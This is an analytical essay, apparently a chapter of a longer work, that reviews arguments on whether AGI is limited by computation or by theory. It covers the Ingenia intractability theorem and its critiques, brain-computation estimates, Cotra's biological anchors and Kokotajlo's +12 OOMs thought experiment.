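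Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly too:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, so that guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the puzzle, with K = k.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the best program.
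5. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable chance of finding a program that does better than guessing. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no useful program exists, the best result will do about as well as a coin flip. If the learning method is fast, the whole procedure is fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result. AI-by-Learning must therefore be intractable, a result van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem. Like other NP-hardness results, it depends on an unproved conjecture, in this case a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP that covers randomized algorithms.

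They conclude from it that any AI engineers have built must have failed to solve the learning problem, because the procedure that produced it finished in a feasible time. They argue that such an AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much its scores improve. They call these systems "decoys", which look human only until somebody tests them carefully. They also argue that engineers could not learn the parts of cognition separately and then assemble them, because if both steps were tractable, learning the whole would be too.

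### Which distribution?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the letter D stands for two different things in this argument. When the researchers introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour well may learn nothing from the puzzle's data. In that case, the second step of the reduction produces no useful program even when a perfect one exists, so the contradiction disappears.

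The proof works if the method has to succeed on every such distribution, and the paper's appendix includes this requirement. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that some of these patterns can't feasibly be learned, and this result isn't specific to people.

Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes a person responds to have the regularities of natural images. By contrast, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that working backwards from the output is infeasible. Data from such a function are easy to generate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from. Nobody has shown that human behaviour in general resembles such data.

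Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make learnable tasks intractable. The only mathematical property of D that the proof uses is that a computer can sample from it, so nothing would change if "AGI" were replaced by "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Learning to classify ImageNet would then be intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. Guerzhoy's second example answers the possible objection that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as n grows. The task is to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, but the proof would make it intractable as well.

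Language models raise a similar difficulty. If a page of text is the situation and the next word somebody writes is the behaviour, these models choose a plausible word far more often than a random pick from tens of thousands of words would. This is only one kind of human behaviour, but the theorem requires performance only slightly better than chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Ingenia so many advantages. Guerzhoy replies that it is not a lower bound, because they also made the task harder by requiring success on arbitrary distributions.

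Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, restricted only in that a computer can sample it in polynomial time. He says both the paper and its first author imply that this restriction is significant. But it would also allow people who produce only random strings of letters, so it captures very little about real human behaviour.

The other repair is to look for a part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms are as hard to work out from their outputs as a hash function. But people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper to follow such algorithms, and the written steps could make the learning problem much easier. If the data leave out the steps, the problem may be hard in a way that is no obstacle to AGI, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret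 random key, which nobody can learn to do. And if people only follow algorithms close to known ones, a learner could find the code for them in its training data.

Guerzhoy adds that any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias. No learner has an advantage on an arbitrary problem, but a learner with suitable assumptions can do very well on a particular kind of problem. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet were convolutional, meaning they look for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, an assumption that suits natural images. Perhaps nobody will find assumptions that suit all of human cognition, but no theorem rules them out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite of the Ingenia theorem, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

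Guerzhoy's main objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, and the researchers have restated their conclusion without answering it. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but they do not cite Guerzhoy's paper. A footnote grants that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and applies the theorem only to performance across all domains. This does not answer the ImageNet example, because the mathematics does not define domain generality, and the brightness task meets its conditions just as well as human behaviour does. They also cite a related claim, relevant to the search for a design, that discovering theories of cognition is itself intractable.

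An account of a talk by van Rooij, published on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024), gives a weaker version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much easier to defend, but it leaves room for AGI through machine learning, since every practical learning method makes additional assumptions.

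### Ways around a hard problem

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues more generally against using complexity theory to set limits on AI. Gwern was answering the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that the difficulty of many real problems would keep AI from far surpassing people. Their argument was about the problems an AI would have to solve, whereas van Rooij and colleagues' is about the difficulty of producing one. But both arguments draw conclusions about practice from the worst case, and Gwern lists many ways in which problems can be easier in practice.

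The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. Researchers have nevertheless solved an instance with 85,900 cities, which allows more than 10^386,000 tours. For another with 1,904,711 cities, they found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. One planning program translated a satellite-scheduling task into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem with almost 20 million variables and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. These instances have structure that a good algorithm can use, and finding a nearly perfect answer often takes far less computation than finding a perfect one.

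Algorithms that use random choices can be faster if an occasional error is acceptable. A specialised algorithm can beat the limits on a general one. For example, some programs sort whole numbers faster than any method that compares items in pairs. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two machines that face the same exponential growth can differ a thousandfold in speed. Sometimes people can change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor, and a driverless car can use laser sensors that would distract a human driver.

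Not all of these escapes work against the Ingenia theorem. Approximation doesn't help, because the theorem applies even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Randomness doesn't help either, because the theorem already allows the learner to use it and to fail most of the time. Faster hardware would help little if the computation doubled with every bit in a situation, since a machine a thousand times faster could handle situations only ten bits longer. Two escapes remain. The first is that human behaviour may be an easy instance of the problem, which is essentially Guerzhoy's objection.

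The second is to change the problem. AGI only has to match people's work, not imitate them, and it can learn from more than examples of human behaviour. A chess program can learn which moves win by playing against itself, and a programming system can run its code to test whether it works. A theorem about learning from samples of human behaviour would not cover these methods, even if its proof were sound.

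Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To outperform people, machines would only need better imperfect shortcuts than the ones we evolved. Brains reach human-level cognition without solving NP-hard problems in the worst case, so an AI at that level would not have to solve them either.

No efficient learner can succeed on every efficiently computable pattern, which is the one result these replies leave intact. A learner works only when its assumptions fit the world it learns from, and, as with AIXI, more computation does not supply those assumptions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the assumptions built into today's networks, together with what the networks absorb from human text, suit the whole range of cognitive work.

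### A mind that no model can capture

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also conclude that AGI is impossible, but their argument is about mathematical modelling. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so they argue that no amount of computation will reproduce human intelligence if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. They made this argument in a 2022 book and renewed it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they write that theirs is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware".

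They believe nobody can, because people and their surroundings are complex systems. Such a system constantly exchanges energy with its environment, its parts depend on one another, and the range of states it can be in changes over time. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. In their view, open-ended conversation and adaptation to new situations depend on the whole system, so partial models will not be enough.

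The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a gambler who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while this gambler has about half a percent of the stake left.

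Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on a sample. In theory, the error is guaranteed to be similar on later data only if those data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any such distribution, so good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about future performance.

The gambling example suggests that non-ergodicity alone is not the obstacle, since two multipliers and a coin flip describe the process completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so the case for impossibility has to rest on the further claim that those systems can't be modelled. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make failure certain. Li and Teng's bound on prediction error, for instance, holds when conditions in use differ from those in training, as long as no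 environment becomes too much more common than it was in training.

Two standard arguments that AGI is possible only slightly weaken Landgrebe and Smith's case. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that this does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate. The second is that a brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They accept that a complex system might be computable if someone knew its equations and exact starting state, but they deny that anyone could obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10^26 interacting particles.

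Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) is a critique of the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. Rapaport notes that the claim that complex systems "cannot" be modelled may mean either that no known mathematics can model them or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but, according to Rapaport, support only the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such an algorithm exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such derivation and instead cite physicists, such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be found.

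Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model of a brain. It has to produce results within the range of human ability, but it may do so by different means. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon, which doesn't rule out getting there by rocket. People get by with incomplete models of the world. They misunderstand puns, respond badly in emergencies and crash cars, and an AGI could make mistakes too. He thinks partial models may even be necessary, since a mind that took in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act.

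The 2026 essay does not supply the missing proof. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, with or without machine learning, but this is a prediction about future research. They concede that flaws in popular AI benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible. They also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So at least one physical system copes with a world it cannot fully model, and they would need to explain why no machine could do the same. If they are right, AGI has no bottleneck in the sense defined at the start, because neither more computation nor more insight would produce it.

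### What a valid proof would have to show

A valid proof that human-level intelligence is intractable to learn would have to define the relevant behaviour or abilities mathematically. It would then have to show that an algorithm that quickly learned these abilities, not just one that quickly learned arbitrary data, could solve a problem already known to be hard. The hard cases would also have to matter for cognitive work, unlike predicting encrypted messages.

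Guerzhoy asks for a proof that the distribution of human behaviour itself can't be learned efficiently, but such a result is difficult to state for one fixed distribution. Suppose, as van Rooij and colleagues do, that some program A generates human behaviour. If A is within the allowed length, a "learner" that ignores its data and prints A solves the problem almost immediately. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but a theorem about all possible learners has to cover it. The proof would therefore have to be about a family of possible minds or tasks that is too varied for any learner to have all the answers built in, but whose members are all relevant to human-level ability.

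A proof that human-level intelligence is too hard to learn from data would also have to account for how children learn. If cognition is computation, a child's brain runs a learning algorithm that reaches human-level ability in about twenty years from a limited amount of experience. Evolution supplied its inductive bias, and finding an equally good one might take an enormous amount of computation. But that computation would go into searching for a design, and the proof would have to show why engineers could not do the search once and then train the resulting system with little computation.

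If a proof met all these conditions and the computation needed grew exponentially with complexity, as it does for AIXItl, no realistic growth in hardware would make it possible to learn human-level intelligence from such data. Progress toward AGI would require different information to learn from or a different target to learn, and finding either would be a matter of theory, not bigger computers.

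## How much computation would a human-level system need?

Most estimates of the computation AGI needs start from the human brain because it is the only known system with human-level intelligence. The rate at which a brain computes suggests how much computing power an AGI would need to run, and the total over the years in which a person grows up gives a first guess at how much computation it would take to train one.

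### How fast does a brain compute?

Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer would need to do the same tasks as a brain. They can't count the brain's own FLOP because it doesn't do floating-point arithmetic.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and he took each one to report edges or movement in its own patch of the image, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take

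10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that computing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain, which evolved for other purposes, worked at about one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that efficiency and Deep Blue played very differently from a person.

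The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, notes that the retina can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal that an expected stimulus is missing. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain adds uncertainty, because the ratio of brain to retina ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With these ratios, Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the neural network figure implies 10^16 to 10^20. However, the networks may use far more computation than predicting the retina's output requires.

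Carlsmith, who wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, puts most weight on counting the signals between neurons. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
2. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
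3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron takes 1 FLOP in the simplest models. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for complications gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Doing this for 10^11 neurons, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within it too, because many of the processes involved are slow. He leaves out other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical messengers and local electric fields, because he doubts they would add much.

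The answer depends on how much neural detail matters. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron would give about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful.

Carlsmith's other methods are rougher. One compares the visual cortex with an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with human vision, then scales up using guesses that he calls "very made-up". The middle guesses give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which implies that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit on the answer, because the brain may not compute by anything like ordinary FLOP. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and published estimates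 range from 10^14 FLOP/s or less to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a system with a better design than the brain's might need far less.

A human-level system would need memory as well as FLOP/s. The full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

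By 2020, a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17. Moravec had predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s, and by his own estimate of the brain's computation, he was roughly right about the hardware. If Carlsmith's central estimate is also about right, at least a wealthy laboratory could by then buy enough computation to run an AGI, but nobody had the software.

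### From running to training

Training a machine learning system takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, about a billion times the 10^10 FLOP it takes to classify one image.

For a person, the nearest equivalent of training is growing up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the computation this takes by multiplying Carlsmith's central estimate by the roughly 30 years it takes a person to reach peak productivity:

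10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a "transformative" model would need, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition differs from that of AGI because it is based on effects rather than abilities, but most of the reasoning applies to both. The figures are based on 2020 methods, so later algorithmic progress would lower them.

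Cotra calls 10^24 FLOP the "lifetime anchor" but doubts that a machine could learn with so little computation. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Human technology also tends to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than nature at manufacturing things. For reasons like these, Cotra raised the median estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP. She then raised it to about 10^28 because companies could already afford the lowest amounts in the range and had not produced a transformative model.

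### The neural-network and genome anchors

Cotra put more weight on a different approach, which starts with a model that runs at about the brain's speed and asks how much data it would need. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of data points. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The effective horizon length is how much the model has to process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, whereas running a company may take years to show results.

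Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times the brain estimate, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. Networks of the time performed about 30 FLOP per second for each parameter (a number adjusted during training), so the model would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little less than the number of synapses in a brain. Measurements of existing networks suggest how N grows with the number of parameters.

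The horizon length, H, is the most uncertain quantity, so Cotra split this approach into three anchors. The median estimate is 10^31 FLOP for a median horizon of about 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 for about nine hours, and 10^38 for about a year.

A long horizon is plausible if AGI needs abilities that natural selection could only test over years, such as learning a complicated new skill. But a model might learn most of what it needs from short tasks and apply it to long ones. Cotra illustrates the difference by supposing that each tenfold longer horizon, from one second up to 32 years, gets a fixed share of the training data left after the shorter ones. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. That is about 150,000 times as long, and the training computation rises in proportion.

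The genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched only through short genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains, and that researchers might do the same. Each data point would be long, about five subjective years on average, because it would have to show how well a genome-like design learns. One data point takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the median total of 3 × 10^33 FLOP corresponds to about two billion data points.

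Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because it would need to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while existing networks performed up to 100. The same reasoning also implied that a model that learned new video games in about an hour should have cost only about $2 million to train. Nobody had built one, despite various attempts, which counted against the anchor.

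Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the weight that Cotra gave each anchor in a 2022 explainer:

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn roughly a thousand times less efficiently than a child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough | 10^31 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
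| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Genome | Researchers can search among designs as compact as a genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |

Another 10% went to an anchor of 10^41 FLOP, based on all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. The last 10% covered the possibility that all these figures are too low.

The medians in the table differ by a factor of ten billion, although the neural-network and genome anchors assume the same running speed. Most of the spread comes from how much experience the system needs, which depends on the learning method. A method that made a brain-sized network learn as efficiently as a child could save most of the computation in the table, so the anchors mostly measure the extra computation needed without a better theory of learning. Cotra considered such a method but saw no plausible way to improve learning that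 much in a few years.

### How large are real training runs?

AI companies seldom publish their training compute, so the figures for recent systems are outside estimates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective essay on Cotra's forecast, puts GPT-3 at about 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The essay uses Epoch AI's data to put growth in the computation used in the largest runs at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP in 2020 becomes about 2 × 10^26 in 2026, which agrees reasonably well with the Grok 4 estimate.

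If the central brain estimate is right, training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood and youth. That is still only a twentieth of Cotra's final median for the lifetime anchor and a twenty-thousandth of her lowest neural-network anchor.

But those anchors are based on the methods of 2020. The same essay reports that algorithmic progress has since tripled the effectiveness of each FLOP every year. Five years at that rate would multiply Grok 4's computation by about 240, to around 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is about ten times the median for the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the median for the short-horizon anchor. The conversion is rough, because it assumes that methods that save computation on today's tasks save as much on the tasks AGI would need. Cotra expected slower progress on those tasks, since researchers can't directly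 measure their progress towards a system nobody has built.

### Why have 500 lifetimes of computation not been enough?

The estimate of the brain's computation could be wrong. Carlsmith's favoured range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, which is still less than Grok 4's training used. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's abilities require that much, but if they do, machines are still short of computation, and that would explain why they don't yet match people.

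If the central estimate is right, the most direct explanation is that machines learn by worse methods than brains do. On this view, a child has a learning algorithm that researchers don't have, and adding computation to a worse algorithm is an inefficient substitute for it. GPT-3 was trained on a hundred lifetimes of reading, which seems to show how much worse its algorithm is.

However, GPT-3 was much smaller than a brain. Its training used 10^23 FLOP on about 10^11 subjective seconds of text, or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of the brain's estimated rate. In total, it used a hundred times as much data as a person does but only a tenth of the computation. Larger networks tend to need less data to reach a given level of performance, so some of the difference in data is due to GPT-3's size, and more computation would make a larger network possible. Nobody knows how much of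 the difference would remain in a network as large as a brain with the same learning method.

Another explanation is that the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the inductive bias that evolution supplied, which may include expectations about faces, objects, physics and the structure of language. A network that starts from random settings has to learn all this during training, so comparing the lifetime figure with a whole training run would be a mistake.

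The size of the genome limits the evolutionary explanation but doesn't rule it out. Whatever evolution contributed has to fit into about 750 megabytes, far less than the storage that a brain's synapses provide. Moravec noted the same contrast, and thought the human brain was mostly regular structure that learning then shapes into particular skills. But a short program can be very hard to find. Researchers would have to work out what the genome specifies, which takes theory, or search for something equivalent, which takes computation. The evolutionary explanation is therefore compatible with either one being the main bottleneck.

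The remaining possibility is that the largest systems have had nearly enough computation and are already close to AGI. It would then not matter much that they need 500 times as much computation to train as a person does, because a company can copy a trained system as often as it likes, while every child has to learn from the beginning. Moravec made this point in 1998, when he expected large computers to do the learning and copy the results into cheap robots.

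*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* leans towards this view. It describes systems that have moved from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and infers that the shortest horizon is too short for AGI and the longest probably unnecessary. This inference needs care because the effective horizon describes the feedback a system gets in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If systems trained mostly on quick feedback can do work that takes hours, then what they learn carries over to longer tasks, which favours the anchors that require less computation. But this doesn't show that such training will also work for tasks that take months, or for learning on the job.

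Training runs so far count somewhat against the lifetime anchor. After adjusting for better methods, they have passed its median of 10^28 FLOP, but they have not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Defenders of the anchor can reply that its distribution has a long tail above the median, and that a new technology takes time to spread. Still, each larger run that falls short makes it less likely that the methods of 2020 were within a factor of a few thousand of a child's efficiency.

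### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed a thought experiment that avoids comparisons with brains. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) In 2016, every computer becomes 10^12 times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, but researchers have only the ideas they actually had between then and 2020. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP now use 10^35. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody would build a transformative AI by the end of 2020.

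*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes five things that researchers could try:

- train a successor to AlphaStar, as large as a human brain, on 30,000 different games, and then on the text and video of the internet
- train a language model with 10^17 parameters, organise many copies of it into "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks, and breed the most successful ones for 50,000 generations
- simulate evolution, with shortcuts that favour intelligence
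- run engineering simulations a million times more detailed than today's, and let a program search through the designs
- simulate a brain from an imperfect scan, run it for a year, adjust it and try again, about ten billion times in all

Kokotajlo put the probability of success at 90%, or 99% if he ignored other people's opinions and the chance that he had overlooked something. The median of Cotra's combined estimate is close to 10^35 FLOP, which implies a probability of about 50%. Kokotajlo uses Cotra's framework and doesn't dispute the estimates of the computation used by the brain or by past training runs, so their disagreement is about how far brute computation can make up for ideas that nobody had in 2020.

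Kokotajlo's best argument is that the projects differ so much from one another. The first two learn from data, the third searches for a new kind of mind, and the last copies an existing one. They would all fail only if every approach lacked something essential, and the only candidate he could think of was a special mental structure so hard to find that even the simulated evolution would miss it.

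A sceptic can reply that these descriptions give the size of each project but not its results. Nobody knows how many adjustments it takes to turn a faulty simulation into a working mind, or whether the method would improve it at all, so even ten billion simulated brain-years may not be enough. Similarly, if each call in a bureaucracy of language models makes mistakes that the other calls can't detect, a larger bureaucracy may only produce more mistakes.

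If the answer to Kokotajlo's question is yes, a finite amount of computation would be enough to make up for every idea that was missing in 2020. A negative answer would support the stronger form of the view that theory is the main bottleneck.

A confident yes would mean only that 2020's ideas were enough for someone with a trillion times more computation, which nobody has. It would not establish that computation is the bottleneck, because a new learning method that cut the requirement from 10^35 to 10^28 FLOP might speed up AGI more than any plausible investment in chips. The thought experiment also gives no reason to expect success at 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, since Kokotajlo chose the projects to fit a budget of 10^35.

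The AI industry has since carried out part of the experiment. At the growth rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute rose about 1.5-millionfold between 2020 and 2026, or six of the twelve orders of magnitude. Systems improved enormously, as Kokotajlo would have expected. But better methods account for a factor of about 700 of that increase. Physical computation grew only about 2,000-fold, so hardware alone has supplied little more than three of the twelve orders of magnitude.

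## How hard is the search for a working design?

Even a laboratory that could afford to train an AGI would need to know which system to train. One proposal is to treat the choice as a search problem. Researchers would list candidate theories of cognition, build a system from each, train it, and test whether it could do the work of a skilled human. They wouldn't need to know in advance which theory would work, as long as the list contained one that did and they had enough computation to keep testing until they found it.

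### The cost of testing every candidate

Suppose a design involves six choices, such as the basic unit of the network, how the units connect, the learning rule, the form of memory, the method of planning and the kind of training data. With ten options for each, there are 10^6 candidates. If each test takes 10^24 FLOP, which is one human lifetime of computation on Carlsmith's central estimate, the whole search takes

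10^6 candidates × 10^24 FLOP = 10^30 FLOP.

That is about 2,000 times the estimate for training Grok 4. If a trial of 10^20 FLOP is enough to judge a candidate, the search takes 10^26 FLOP, or a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how many candidates there are. Adding a seventh choice would multiply both totals by ten.

The saving depends on whether small trials predict large-scale results. Some bad designs will look promising, and researchers will have to train them at full scale to find out. If a fraction f of the candidates pass the small trial, the total is

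10^26 + f × 10^30 FLOP.

The compute required doubles to 2 × 10^26 FLOP if one candidate in 10,000 passes the small trials, and rises to about 10^28 if one in 100 passes. The trials may also reject the design that works, so even a search that uses little compute can fail.

This can happen when a design's advantage appears only at a larger scale. Say design A has an error of 1.0 at 10^20 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by 10%. Design B starts at 1.1, but its error falls by 15% each time. At 10^24 FLOP, A's error is 0.66 and B's is 0.57, so a laboratory that tested only at 10^20 FLOP would have kept the worse design. If it had also tested both designs at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, it would have seen that B improves faster, and would have used only 11% more computation.

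That works only if the trend continues, and researchers have to measure it again for each design because, as *10 quick takes about AGI* notes, scaling laws are facts about particular architectures and training algorithms. If the post is right that systems before 2019 were too small for many good ideas to work, small trials at the time would have rejected those ideas. A theory that explained which small results carry over to large systems could reduce the computation needed for the search ten-thousandfold in this example, without making any system better.

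Researchers have run smaller searches of this kind. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) describes a program that evolved neural networks to recognise pictures. The researchers calculated how much computation each network used by multiplying the operations per batch of examples by the number of batches, for both training and validation. They then added up the totals for all the networks in the experiment, including the ones that failed.

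### The computation in evolution

Evolution is the only search we know of that has produced human-level intelligence. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats it as an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, because if repeated mutation discovered the algorithms behind reasoning, they can't be too complicated. A commenter replied that evolution had a vast amount of "compute" in physical systems.

Cotra's evolution anchor is an attempt to put a number on that amount. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the derivation, which goes as follows:

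1. Animals with neurons have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, or about 10^16 seconds.
2. Most animals at any time were tiny. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s.
3. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment, so together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s.
4. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

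This is 2 × 10^14 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach it in about 26 years.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by counting neurons. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and up to about 10^10 FLOP/s with a very detailed one. They concluded that a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Over that year it would perform between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which puts Cotra's figure near the low end. They thought that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough.

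Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. This omission is the main objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. In the online discussion of that piece, one contributor accepts that the environment may take little computation for Cotra's other anchors, which assume training environments like today's, but finds this much harder to justify for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating nature molecule by molecule would be hopeless, but they doubt that anyone would need to. An artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of the ancient savannah or sea.

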